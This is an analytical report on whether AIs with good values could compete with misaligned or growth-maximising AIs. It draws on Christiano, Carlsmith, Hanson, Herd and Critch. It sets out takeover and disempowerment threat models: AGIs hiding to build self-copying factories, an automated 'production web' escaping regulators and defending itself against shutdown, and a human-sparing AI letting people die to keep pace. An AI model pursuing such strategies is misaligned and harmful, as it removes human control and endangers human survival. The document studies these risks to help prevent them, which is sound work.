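*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) argues that natural selection favours patience over selfishness. Anyone who cares what happens in a thousand years has reason to survive and gather resources until then, whether they want a universe of happy people or of copies of themselves. Impatient agents spend their resources sooner and lose influence. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and earn 5 per cent a year. If one spends 4 per cent of his fortune each year and the other spends 1 per cent, the second is about 19 times as rich after a century.

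Selection seems to have favoured selfish urges in the past, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals don't plan for the distant future, so they needed to evolve direct urges to eat and breed. Parents also can't pass their values on exactly to their children, just as a charitable foundation can't pass its values on exactly to new staff. Machines might overcome both limits. Selection would then not favour one long-term goal over another, because agents with any such goal would expand equally well.

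The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that this assumes people can build machines with stable, altruistic values before much more evolution takes place, and that those machines can compete with messier designs that might work better. Christiano thought people would probably manage the transition, though he put the chance below 90 per cent. He replied that a messier rival unable to reason about the future could win in the long run only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else, which is a large exception in an argument about human survival.

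Another difficulty is that most people care little about the far future. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss. If people and badly aligned AIs each start with 100 units, and the AIs save all of theirs for the long term while people save only 10, people end up with about 9 per cent of the total savings. Their share need not fall further, and 9 per cent of a vast economy could support humanity many times over if nobody could take it.

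Dai replied that even a one-time loss could waste much of the universe's potential value. He also worried that an AI that respects its users' wishes will act on their mistaken ones too, and will do worse than a rival that pursues its own goals directly. Christiano shared part of this worry, since people might hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed sensible at the time.

### When an agreement is not enough

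Carlsmith discussed the problem in a 2025 talk and in an interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*. He thinks discussions of "Moloch", including Scott Alexander's essay, conflate two problems that need different remedies. The first is the multipolar trap, an example of what he calls negative-sum dynamics. Everyone involved wants it to stop, so he is fairly optimistic that advanced civilisations will learn to make agreements that stop it. In the second, an agent's values put it at a disadvantage, and its rival does not want to change this.

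The factory-building game at the start of this report is a negative-sum case, because both AIs want the people on the land to live. Each gets 5 units if both hold back and 1 if both build, and an AI that builds alone gets 6. If they play repeatedly with new tracts of land, each can hold back for as long as the other does, and build in every later round if the other ever builds. Breaking the arrangement then earns 6 units once and 1 in each round after that. If w is the chance of another round, holding back pays better when

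5 / (1 − w) > 6 + w / (1 − w)

This is true whenever w is more than one in five.

Now suppose AI B doesn't care about people. It no longer loses 2 units for each tract that either AI builds over, but A still does.

| | B leaves its tract alone | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves its tract alone | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| A builds | 6, 2 | 1, 5 |

A simple agreement to hold back wouldn't benefit B, which gets 5 units whether both hold back or both build. A could give B some of its units to leave the land alone, and would gain from any transfer below 4 units. If they divided the gain evenly, A would give B 2 units, leaving A with 3 and B with 7. The people on both tracts would live, but A would have less than half as much as B and might have to give up more units in the next round. If so, A's share would keep shrinking, in line with the argument's third premise.

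This is still a mild case, because B is only indifferent. A growth-maximising agent wants the factories for their own sake, so it would demand more.

### Where good values could be a handicap

Some goals are also harder to give to an AI than others. An engineer can count clicks on a website much more easily than measure whether people's lives are going well. Carlsmith sets this problem aside and asks what would happen if engineers could give an AI any goal they liked. He still finds several ways an agent with good values might be at a disadvantage.

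Moral constraints are the most familiar disadvantage, since an agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than one that is willing to. But a reputation for honesty attracts partners, which may make up for the lost options where others can check what an agent has done. A related problem is that the most productive way to run an economy might involve suffering or exploitation. Carlsmith notes that the record of free societies outcompeting tyrannies, which people sometimes cite in reply, covers only a century or two and a small sample of possible systems, all run by humans.

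Caution also takes time. An AI that wants its successors to share its values has to check that they do, while one that doesn't mind if those values drift can skip this step. Suppose each redesign makes an AI 10 per cent more productive, and a careless AI redesigns itself every month while a careful one takes two months. If they start out equal, after two years the careless AI is about three times as productive as the careful one. An AI that doesn't check whether its methods cause suffering can also launch space probes sooner than one that does.

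Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, but it is hard to say which side this would favour. An AI with good values may also have to protect frail human bodies, which its rivals can ignore.

Carlsmith considers growth-maximising agents the most worrying case. A paperclip maximiser dislikes waste because wasted metal can't become paperclips, so it has reason to agree to limits. A growth-maximising agent may be happy to use up everything it takes. It would also have to be highly intelligent. Carlsmith points out that real locusts and cancers are poor models of long-run success, since a cancer usually dies with its host and neither locusts nor cancers can build a spaceship. He now regrets calling these agents "locusts" because the word treats them as enemies, when other people might hope to bargain with them.

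Carlsmith admits that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose the rival from all possible value systems. The strategy-stealing assumption only has to hold against rivals that actually arise. This is a fair limit on the argument, but competition could itself produce the kind of rival he chooses if it rewards agents that turn a means, such as power, into an end. Selection would then gradually push agents towards maximising growth, even if nobody set out to build a growth-maximising agent.

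Greater intelligence might not stop competition from favouring AIs that care less about morality. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith supposes that there are moral truths and that any superintelligence would discover them. If caring less about those truths made an agent more powerful, enough selection for power would favour agents that cared less. He compares this to a branch of mathematics in which being wrong somehow made people stronger. Selection for general intelligence would improve their mathematics, but selection for power would leave them with a blind spot in that branch.

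### How waste could win a race

Hanson's 1998 model of space colonisation shows how using resources wastefully could become the winning strategy. Colonists send probes, which he calls seeds, to "oases" such as stars. Each seed that arrives builds a colony, which then launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. The average number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey is

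G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has gathered, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive.

Suppose a colony at the frontier can produce a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, so G is 1,000. Another lineage launches much sooner, when it can produce only 2,000 seeds. Its G is only 2, but its numbers still double with every generation, and it pulls ahead. A third lineage could then overtake it by launching sooner still. This continues until G falls to 1, when launching any sooner would make the lineage die out. Frontier colonists therefore use their whole surplus to spread faster.

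Colonies would also spend far more resources on tougher seeds. If only one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the risk in each light-year raises the survival rate to the square root of that, or one in a million. Each tougher seed is then a million times as likely to survive, so a colony would spend up to a million times as much on it.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry ignore anything that takes too long to exploit, so a few inhabited planets might survive in regions the frontier has passed. Earth is in a worse position because the colonists would start there. In the model, if seeds face a constant risk of loss in flight, colonists don't leave an oasis until growth there has begun to slow. If the first colonists did the same, they would use the solar system's quickest sources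 of growth before they left.

The model assumes that values vary, that colonies act independently, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to shape the frontier. It also holds technology fixed and leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis. In a later paper, Hanson (2008) writes that the "personalities" that prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

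Shulman's Eudaimonians could copy the wasteful strategy. Early in the race, they would burn resources for speed whenever this gained them more in the end. They would stop as the universe filled up, because burning resources to reach new galaxies is pointless when none are left to claim. How much they lost would depend on how much speed they could gain by burning resources. The table shows how far a faster lineage must travel to make up a gap of 10 light-years.

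| Advantage in speed | Distance needed to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,000 light-years |
| One part in a million | 10 million light-years |
| One part in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years |

Our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so an advantage of 1 per cent would be decisive before anyone left the galaxy. But one of a trillionth would never matter, because the expansion of the universe puts everything more than about 16 billion light-years away out of reach.

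Shulman's trillionth is the burden of carrying extra instructions, which is probably tiny. Carlsmith is concerned with the disadvantage of refusing to burn resources. In his example, an agent that reaches a new galaxy can burn most of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A growth-maximising agent would do so. A utilitarian agent that refused would lose the race, and one that agreed would keep up but have much less left to turn into happy lives. Nobody knows whether physics allows such a trade. If it does, the strategy-stealing assumption fails even for an agent with unlimited patience.

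### Keeping people alive cannot wait

An AI that wants the people now living to survive has to feed them this year and keep the Earth habitable throughout the competition, whereas a utilitarian can put off creating happy people for a billion years. The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore a much better reason to expect human values to survive than to expect humans to.

An AI that values people would have the most difficulty competing while industry is still on Earth. To keep up with a rival that ignored its waste heat, it would have to overheat the planet, which would kill the people it wanted to protect. Once most industry is in space, sparing the Earth requires giving up so little that an AI could do it and still follow its rival's strategy in nearly every other respect.

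An AI under pressure might look for ways to postpone even this. It could record everyone's DNA, let people die, and use the records to make new people after the race. A human genome takes up about 750 megabytes, so 8 billion would need about 6 exabytes. Shulman thought a probe might have to carry many exabytes of data anyway. Humanity might then return, but everyone alive at the start would be dead.

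A less extreme plan would be to shelter 10,000 people in a sealed habitat and repopulate the Earth later. At the earlier figure of 1.2 kilowatts per person, making their food from electricity would take about 12 megawatts, roughly the average output of two large offshore wind turbines. Feeding 8 billion people this way would take almost 10 terawatts, about half of all the energy people use today. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would count sheltering only 10,000 people as near-extinction. The closer the race, the more an AI that cared about humanity in general would be tempted to preserve the species by keeping very few people alive.

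Few people know what they would do with a galaxy, so an AI that leaves the choice to them would also have to keep them alive until they make it. An AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, wouldn't have to protect anyone.

Having people to protect also exposes an AI to threats. A rival could demand territory in return for not poisoning the Earth's air. The AI could not make a matching threat against a paperclip maximiser that puts off making paperclips, because there would be no paperclips yet to destroy.

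### Whether competition could favour good values

Beren Millidge, whose essay on capital ownership compared people to the old aristocracy, is more hopeful about competition itself. In a December 2025 keynote, he argued that fierce competition doesn't usually produce a single ruthless winner. Like Hutchinson, he points to the diversity of plankton. One cause he gives is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage.

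A standard model from biology shows how this can restrain aggression. "Hawks" always fight over a resource, while "doves" share it with other doves and retreat from hawks. Suppose the resource is worth 2 units and the loser of a fight loses 10. Hawks do well while they are rare because they mostly meet doves. As they become more common, they meet each other more often. Each hawk wins half of these fights, so it loses 4 units per fight on average. The two types do equally well when one in five is a hawk, so hawks never take over.

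Peaceful AIs might survive among aggressive ones the way doves survive among hawks in the hawk-dove game, by giving up whatever the aggressor wants. But an AI guarding the Earth can't do that without abandoning the people on it. A mix of peaceful and aggressive AIs would therefore not guarantee that any of them kept protecting humans.

Millidge also argues that competition created human values. Affection and friendship help animals cooperate, while anger and envy lead them to punish cheats. A group that works together can defeat rivals who fight alone. He therefore disagrees with Alexander's view that spare resources protect what people value, and thinks that without competitive pressure, values mostly drift at random. AIs might cooperate even better than people, because they could remember all their past dealings and inspect one another's thoughts.

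Carlsmith answers this in the ForeCast interview with an analogy in which small fish create middle-sized fish, which then consider creating big fish. The middle-sized fish might reason that the process has gone well so far, since it produced them, but the big fish will eat them. Likewise, a process that created human values could later create something that has no use for humans.

Some readers of Millidge's talk objected that an AI can cooperate without feeling friendship, by calculating when cooperation benefits it and stopping when it no longer does. Millidge allows for this. He thinks rules such as "thou shalt not steal" are useful shortcuts for minds that can't work out every case, so AIs with enough computing power might not need them.

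He also lists conditions under which cooperative values tend to evolve. AIs could meet most of these conditions with each other, but people dealing with much stronger AIs mostly could not.

| Condition | Among AIs | Between AIs and people |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Possible | No, once AIs run the economy |
| Gains from trade | Likely | Smaller as human work loses value |
| Repeated dealings | Yes | Yes, but people have little to withhold |
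| Reputation | Strong, if AIs can monitor one another | Useful only if other AIs mind how people are treated |
| Good communication | Perhaps by sharing internal states directly | Mostly through language |

Equal power matters most, because without it people cannot punish an AI that breaks an agreement. Millidge accepts that cooperation among AIs need not include humans. He suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part in AI society, but faster communication would not by itself make people stronger or more useful.

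People might do better if some of the AIs with power cared about them. Millidge expects such AIs to band together against a dangerous one, which might be stronger than any one of them but weaker than all of them combined. AIs might also merge, with each partner's goals counting in proportion to the power it brings. If a human-sparing AI with 1 per cent of the power joined, the merged AI might devote up to 1 per cent of its resources to people, far more than they would need once industry had moved into space. This would work only if the human-sparing AI joined while it still had power to offer and the merged AI could not abandon the agreement later.

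## Whether a weaker party could be defended

The argument's fourth premise is that an AI with 1 per cent of all power couldn't defend the Earth against stronger AIs, because once an AI has fallen far enough behind, stronger parties can and will take the land, energy and climate that people need. If it could defend the Earth, it would not have to merge with stronger AIs to keep people alive.

### What an attack costs

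The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to take or destroy something with the resources needed to protect it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones: if a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. Armies have long used the same ratio as a rule of thumb for how many attackers they need per defender at the point where they try to break through a line, since advancing soldiers are more exposed than those behind cover.

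Suppose an attacker has to spend k units for every unit the defender spends. A defender with a share s of all resources can then hold out against everyone else combined if

k × s > 1 − s

If attackers must spend three times as much as a defender to win, the defender needs more than a quarter of all resources to survive an attack in which all its rivals spend everything they have. With 1 per cent of resources it needs a ratio better than 99:1, and with a millionth it needs nearly a million to one. A party that far behind could not survive such an attack.

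A richer attacker would seldom have a reason to spend enough to overwhelm a weaker defender. An attacker that wants territory for its own use won't spend more than the territory is worth. If attacking takes three times as much spending as defending, a defender can make land worth 90 units unprofitable to attack by spending slightly more than 30, however rich the attacker is. If most industry had moved into space, and the Earth were worth only the sunlight it blocks, it would be worth about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the whole economy. An AI with a millionth of all resources could then protect it by spending about 0.015 per cent of what it owned. But while most industry is still on Earth, the planet is worth nearly as much as the whole economy, and no minor power could spend enough to make it unprofitable to attack.

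*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes a similar effect in a model of computer crime. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first spends more too, then cuts back, and eventually gives up. But the defender in this model is richer than the attacker, unlike an AI that had been falling behind for years. An attacker that fears the defender will become dangerous later may also use far more resources to defeat it than its territory is worth.

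The balance also depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Defence has usually had the advantage in war, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), but the balance can refer to the damage an attack does as well as to the chance of conquest. A country that can stop any invasion may still be unable to stop a bombardment.

### The Andaman Islanders

A treaty protects people only if enough of the parties keep it, but a party that nobody can dislodge doesn't need one. Assadi therefore treats a strong defensive advantage as a way to avoid competitive pressure without collective action. The Andamanese, whom he gives as a possible example, had neither an agreement with farming peoples nor an army that could beat them, so they were safe only while no ship could reach their islands.

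Once ships could make the crossing, the islanders' safety depended on whether anyone wanted to come. Sailors had known of the Andaman Islands for centuries but mostly kept away, partly because the islanders attacked people who landed. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Britain wanted a remote place for prisoners, and in 1858 it founded a permanent penal colony there. The Great Andamanese, a group of tribes who numbered several thousand, fought the settlers with bows and lost. Measles, influenza and syphilis killed many more of them than the fighting did, and the 1961 census counted only 19 Great Andamanese.

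A defence that relies on the limits of other people's technology can fail when that technology improves, and the islanders could neither foresee the change nor match it. They didn't have to own anything very valuable to lose their land, since Britain only wanted a site for a prison. Most of those who died were not the targets of any attack, and people living among AIs could die this way too.

### One attacker among many owners

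Seth Herd's post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes a pessimistic case that assumes every AI does what its owner wants. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because the people in charge of AI projects like power and because obedience is probably easier to build than good values. The first owner could try to stop anyone else from building one, which writers on AI call a "pivotal act". But if AI improves fairly slowly, this would mean sabotaging rivals and then watching the whole world, at the risk of a nuclear war. Herd thinks the first owners might not dare. If so, more and more people would acquire AGIs that can improve themselves.

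Any of these owners could order an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and use them to become more intelligent and better armed. The AGI could work underground or far from Earth if it had to. Whoever did this first would probably win, and the most ruthless owners would have an advantage because they would accept more destruction. Herd describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. In the repeated game described earlier, each AI held back because its rival could retaliate in later rounds, but a rival destroyed in the first round can't retaliate.

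The number of owners matters a great deal. Suppose each owner independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of ordering such an attack. The table shows the chance of a century without a successful attack.

| Number of owners | If every attack succeeds | If one attack in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41% | 99% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 37% |

Herd uses the record of the nine states with nuclear weapons as a comparison. He concludes that people might survive if a handful of governments controlled a handful of superintelligent AIs, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs found some way of coordinating that no human has thought of. The table supports his view that survival would not last indefinitely, since even with nine owners and a defence that stops 99 attacks in 100, the chance of survival falls to about 41 per cent after 10,000 years. But if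 the risk kept falling, as it might if owners learned to watch one another, the total risk could stay small forever.

After discussing the post with readers, Herd came to think the danger was so obvious that the first group with an AGI would probably try to stop the rest. He hopes this group would declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits of its AI.

Herd's argument depends on a hidden attacker catching up with everyone else. An attacker that starts with a thousandth of the others' resources and grows at the same rate as they do still has a thousandth when it strikes. If their resources double every year and the attacker's double every six months, it needs about ten years to catch up. Secrecy would probably slow its growth, because it could not buy what it needed openly, and others might detect the heat from a large industry.

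But a defender that chooses to stay small gives up this protection. If the AIs that care about people leave the asteroids and most of the Sun's output alone, another AI can use them to build a much larger force. These AIs may therefore have to expand almost as fast as their rivals just to keep the Earth safe.

Herd also cites an argument by Eli Tyre that doesn't require attack to be easier than defence in general. An attacker can choose how to fight, so it will look for a method that takes few resources and is hard to detect or stop. A defence that works against nine methods out of ten may be of little use against an attacker that finds the tenth.

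Bostrom gave a more general version of this worry in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, there is no effective global governance, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy the world if they could.

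Mass destruction might become so easy that a few individuals could carry it out. A great power might also be able to strike first safely. Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years, so proving the hypothesis would not prove that humans die out. He says nobody has good grounds for assuming the urn contains no black ball, but he doesn't claim to know that it contains one. His main remedies are much stronger policing and global governance, and full competition rules out both by definition.

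### Whether more spending helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides spend more. In one of their models, a computer system has a fixed number of flaws. Attacker and defender search for them independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found. If there are N flaws, the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the expected number of usable flaws is

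S = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side spends more than N, after which extra effort finds nothing new. The table gives the results for ten flaws.

| Defender's effort | Usable flaws, attacker spends the same | Usable flaws, attacker spends ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides spend little on finding flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker benefits if both spend more. Once both spend a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, and eventually even an attacker with ten times the budget has none left to exploit.

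Their model of a ground invasion behaves similarly. Suppose a border has ten places to attack, each with room for only one unit of troops, and attackers need to outnumber defenders two to one to break through. Five units of defenders spread evenly can then stop an army of any size, because only one unit can attack at each place. With fewer defenders, the attacker can break through by concentrating on a few places. France fortified part of its eastern border before the Second World War but did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan exploited the gap.

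These models give a good reason to doubt the fourth premise, because in them a defender's safety depends on whether it can cover every opening, not on its share of the world's wealth. An AI whose share of all resources fell from half to a thousandth could still become safer if its total resources grew and what it had to protect did not.

The result has limits. The invasion model covers a single battle, so an attacker that can replace its losses might wear the defenders down over repeated battles. New software also brings new flaws, and the defender has to find them faster than they appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern applies to missile defence, though they think it may apply to swarms of drones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that some uses of AI may favour attack even when the defender has the better system. This would matter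 most once a technology had stopped improving, because the leaders could no longer rely on being ahead.

In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an attacker's AI strengthens the attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect is zero if the defender uses no AI, and it grows as the defender relies on AI more. A defender that spends nothing on defense remains vulnerable, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out about companies that neglect their security.

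Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to deliberately favour defence over attack when developing technology. His 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" calls this "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. People would speed up technologies that protect without giving anyone much power to attack, such as secure software, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. He argues that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, also tend to be freer. The FAQ page *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* reports his view that AI would ultimately favour defence in computer security, because defenders could patch every flaw. It also cautions that this way of thinking is less useful for a conflict between humanity and a hostile superhuman AI, which would have a large technological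 lead.

Defensive technology would help people most if it arrived early. Once everyone has it, it protects whatever each party already holds, including the holdings of AIs that care nothing for people. An AI that spares humans might keep the Earth for good if it controlled the planet at that point, but if another AI were in control, the same defences would keep out anyone trying to rescue the people there.

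### Distance as a defence

Many people who expect defence to win in the long run are thinking of space. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours describes an analysis by Beren Millidge of a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy, 2.5 million light-years apart. A beam of light gives no warning, but the attacker has to aim it using information that will be 5 million years out of date when the beam arrives. Projectiles can correct their course on the way, but at 90 per cent of light speed they could give the defender over a quarter of a million years of warning, and a small push is enough to make them miss. An invasion fleet has to slow down, which makes it easy to see. A defender that spreads out over billions of habitats on random paths would be almost impossible to destroy, and an attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain.

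A commenter on Carlsmith's talk about whether good values can compete put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. They reasoned that whoever reaches a distant resource first can guard it with a small part of what it yields. On this view, letting growth-maximising agents compete freely might reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent, much less than Carlsmith feared. The estimate is an intuition, and the commenter acknowledged that it could be wrong because the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge attacks.

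The commenter also raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a weak party could start it, no defence would help. The commenter put the chance that this is possible at perhaps 40 per cent. *Destroying the universe*, however, finds no reliable way to trigger the change, even with arbitrarily powerful technology.

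Distance gives much less protection within one solar system. Light takes about 500 seconds to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so an attacker near the Sun would see a target near the Earth as it was 500 seconds earlier, and its beam would take another 500 seconds to arrive. In those 1,000 seconds, a habitat accelerating at random at a hundredth of the Earth's gravity could move only about 50 kilometres, whereas over 5 million years it could end up almost anywhere. The Earth can't dodge, and anyone can calculate its position far in advance. Wiblin considers humanity today as vulnerable as a civilisation can be, because it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit.

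People could leave Earth. If ten colonies each had an independent 50 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand. But the chances would not be independent if the same AI was hunting all of them. A head start would also protect a ship only temporarily from a faster pursuer. If the ship left at 10 per cent of light speed, a pursuer that set out 100 years later at 11 per cent would catch up after another 1,000 years. Buterin warned in his essay that even Mars might not be safe from a hostile superintelligence.

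Assadi mentions that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will make it impossible to travel between groups of galaxies. That is far too late to help people who need somewhere to live before then.

### Defending bodies

An AI can keep copies of itself in many places, run on many sources of power and stay switched off until a war ends, whereas a person has only one body, which can't go long without air, water, food or a tolerable temperature. The offence-defence balance in the same war can therefore be different for the AIs and for the people they protect. A human-sparing AI might win the war but fail to keep any of those people alive.

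This could happen without anyone attacking people. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Most of the deaths would be in countries that had not been bombed. Other researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but the world's grain stocks would last only a few months if harvests failed. Without considering people at all, AIs fighting over energy on or near the Earth could block sunlight in other ways or heat the planet with their industry.

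Protecting people also means protecting everything they depend on. If air, water, food and temperature each had an independent 95 per cent chance of staying within safe limits through a war, the chance that all four did would be about 81 per cent. The chance that all four stayed within those limits through five such wars would be about 36 per cent.

People's bodies would be just as fragile in space as on Earth. According to an article in Nautilus, a large enough hole in a colony's dome could kill thousands. A habitat would also need machines to supply what the Earth provides naturally, and those machines would need defending too. Deep shelters on Earth might withstand more, but they would hold only a small part of the population.

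An AI that wanted to save most people would therefore have to prevent fighting near the Earth, since winning it would not be enough. It could keep its factories and computers far away, so its enemies had less reason to strike near people. But its forces would then be further from the planet they were supposed to guard.

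## Whether human institutions could still limit the competition

People still have governments, and a government could prevent a war near the Earth more easily than one AI among many rivals could. The argument's first premise is that no ruler, agreement or secure defence limits the competition. This is false today because courts enforce contracts, regulators can close factories, and police can switch off data centres. It would become true only if people lost these powers or failed to use them in time.

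### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how people might lose these powers without anyone trying to take them away. His main story has seven steps:

1. Software companies sell a tool that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and firms that don't use it fall behind.
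2. The most automated firms trade more and more with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Together with robot-run manufacturers they can build almost anything without outside help. Critch calls this network the "production web".
3. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers in the web, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. Banks are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records they used to audit.
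5. People receive a wealth of very cheap goods, so nobody can persuade a court that the firms are harming consumers.
6. Everyone eventually realises that the firms' goals conflict with human survival. By then people depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' facilities are too well defended to shut down.
7. Industry gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer live.

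In this scenario, each firm tries, roughly, to produce as much as it can. People die, though nobody wants to kill them, because industry destroys things that people need and machines don't.

The fifth step relies on a real feature of American competition law, which for decades has judged companies mainly by their effect on consumers. But other laws protect water and air whatever happens to prices, so the story also needs those laws to fail. In another version of the story, Critch describes one way this could happen. Governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or lose importance. By then, shutting down the web of firms would mean a civil war against it and everyone who depends on it.

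A faster version takes little more than a year. Automated organisations discourage regulation by giving away houses, cars and yachts. Three of them then start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if materials lasted. Few parliaments could pass a law in ten days. Real factories need long supply chains, so this rate is only a guess about very advanced robotics, but the slower version doesn't depend on it.

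### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

Critch calls the pressure to automate a "robust agent-agnostic process", and explains the term with the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because the group keeps going if one person wanders off, and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, adds in a comment (as tkgilbert) that the structure of a market explains such outcomes better than the behaviour of particular firms does.

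In the production web, companies might automate managers before engineers or the reverse, and banks might disappear or automate themselves. The result is the same because slower producers lose business to faster ones. Shutting down one company or correcting one AI therefore achieves little, since another takes its place. Critch thinks it may even be easier to change the whole group's direction than to stop one member from following.

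Suppose two countries each build a system to detect attacks and set it to retaliate with everything they have. If one system malfunctions, everyone may die. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them a false report.

Critch recommends working on both the participants and the process. Developers could give AIs a strong preference against pushing people aside, and governments could reduce the competitive pressure at the same time. He notes that some processes of this kind are beneficial, and supports a proposal for companies to compete at finding better ways to regulate AI.

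One reader who admired the post still doubted its assumption that firms always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. Such delays would give governments more time, but they wouldn't protect people if governments did nothing with it. Another reader thought the largest dangers come from AIs with goals of their own, and that the post distracts from those dangers. Critch's story partly supports this objection, because in it the firms' real objectives come from early training and nobody can read them, and well-aligned AIs might behave differently.

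### Whether loyal AIs would warn people

Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, argued this point in the comments. A firm whose AI truly serves its shareholders can also automate completely, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. He asked when such a firm would start using its resources against those shareholders. If the economy became dangerous to the shareholders, a loyal AI would warn them and act for them, for example by campaigning for a new law. On this view, the main problem in the story is badly aligned AIs rather than competition.

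Critch answered that he had meant to describe a failure to bargain, in which everyone takes part in a system they all think is bad. He also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks, because AIs will be aligned to different degrees and small faults can compound. For example, 0.9999 is close to 1, but multiplying it by itself a million times gives almost zero.

That arithmetic assumes that every fault matters and that nobody repairs any. Owners who can still replace a faulty AI are in a much better position, so Christiano's reply is strong as long as they can do so.

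The failure to bargain is harder to address. A shareholder who heeds his AI's warning can close his firm, but he bears the whole cost while other firms carry on, like the fish farmer in Scott Alexander's example who runs a filter while the others pollute. The warning is much more useful if a government, or an agreement among the AIs, can make every firm stop. Loyal AIs might help bring that about, but they would be loyal to the people who own or control them, and most people own very little.

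### When people become a minority

In a later paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman classify the ways AI could lead to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort these by who intends the killing, which may be states, other institutions, individuals, AIs or nobody. Every possible case fits at least one of these five categories, so people have to prevent all of them to survive.

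The unintentional case is closest to the argument about competition. In this scenario, robots become good companions, and many people come to believe robots deserve moral rights. More and more countries grant them legal rights, and some let them vote and hold office. From 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon do almost every job. Humans become a minority of both customers and voters. Landowners then find that solar panels and other machine infrastructure pay better than crops. Pollution that harms only humans gets worse in some regions. Robots kill some violent protesters, but most people die of starvation or other side effects within a few years after the world abandons farming.

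Firms escape the law in the production web, whereas in this scenario the law still works but mostly benefits robots. This is a problem for proposals to make AIs safer by giving them rights, although a country could let AIs own property and make contracts without letting them vote. It might be hard to keep denying them the vote if they could pay for political campaigns, or if most people had come to see them as friends.

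Critch and Tsimerman don't present the scenario as inevitable, and they deliberately leave out solutions. They also leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which some economic models of competition with machines predict. They point out that preventing omnicide requires someone to have the power to prevent it, whether that power is centralised or spread widely.

### Why institutions have served people

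People could lose influence long before they were outvoted. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile system. They argue that people influence institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because institutions need people to function, and that AI removes much of this need.

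Companies need workers, so they have to pay them, and the workers spend their wages on things people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a ruler who treats them badly risks strikes, desertion and revolt. Culture also depends on people, since an idea that ruined everyone who believed it would have trouble spreading. If AIs did the work, paid the taxes, fought the wars and passed ideas to one another, institutions would have less reason to look after people.

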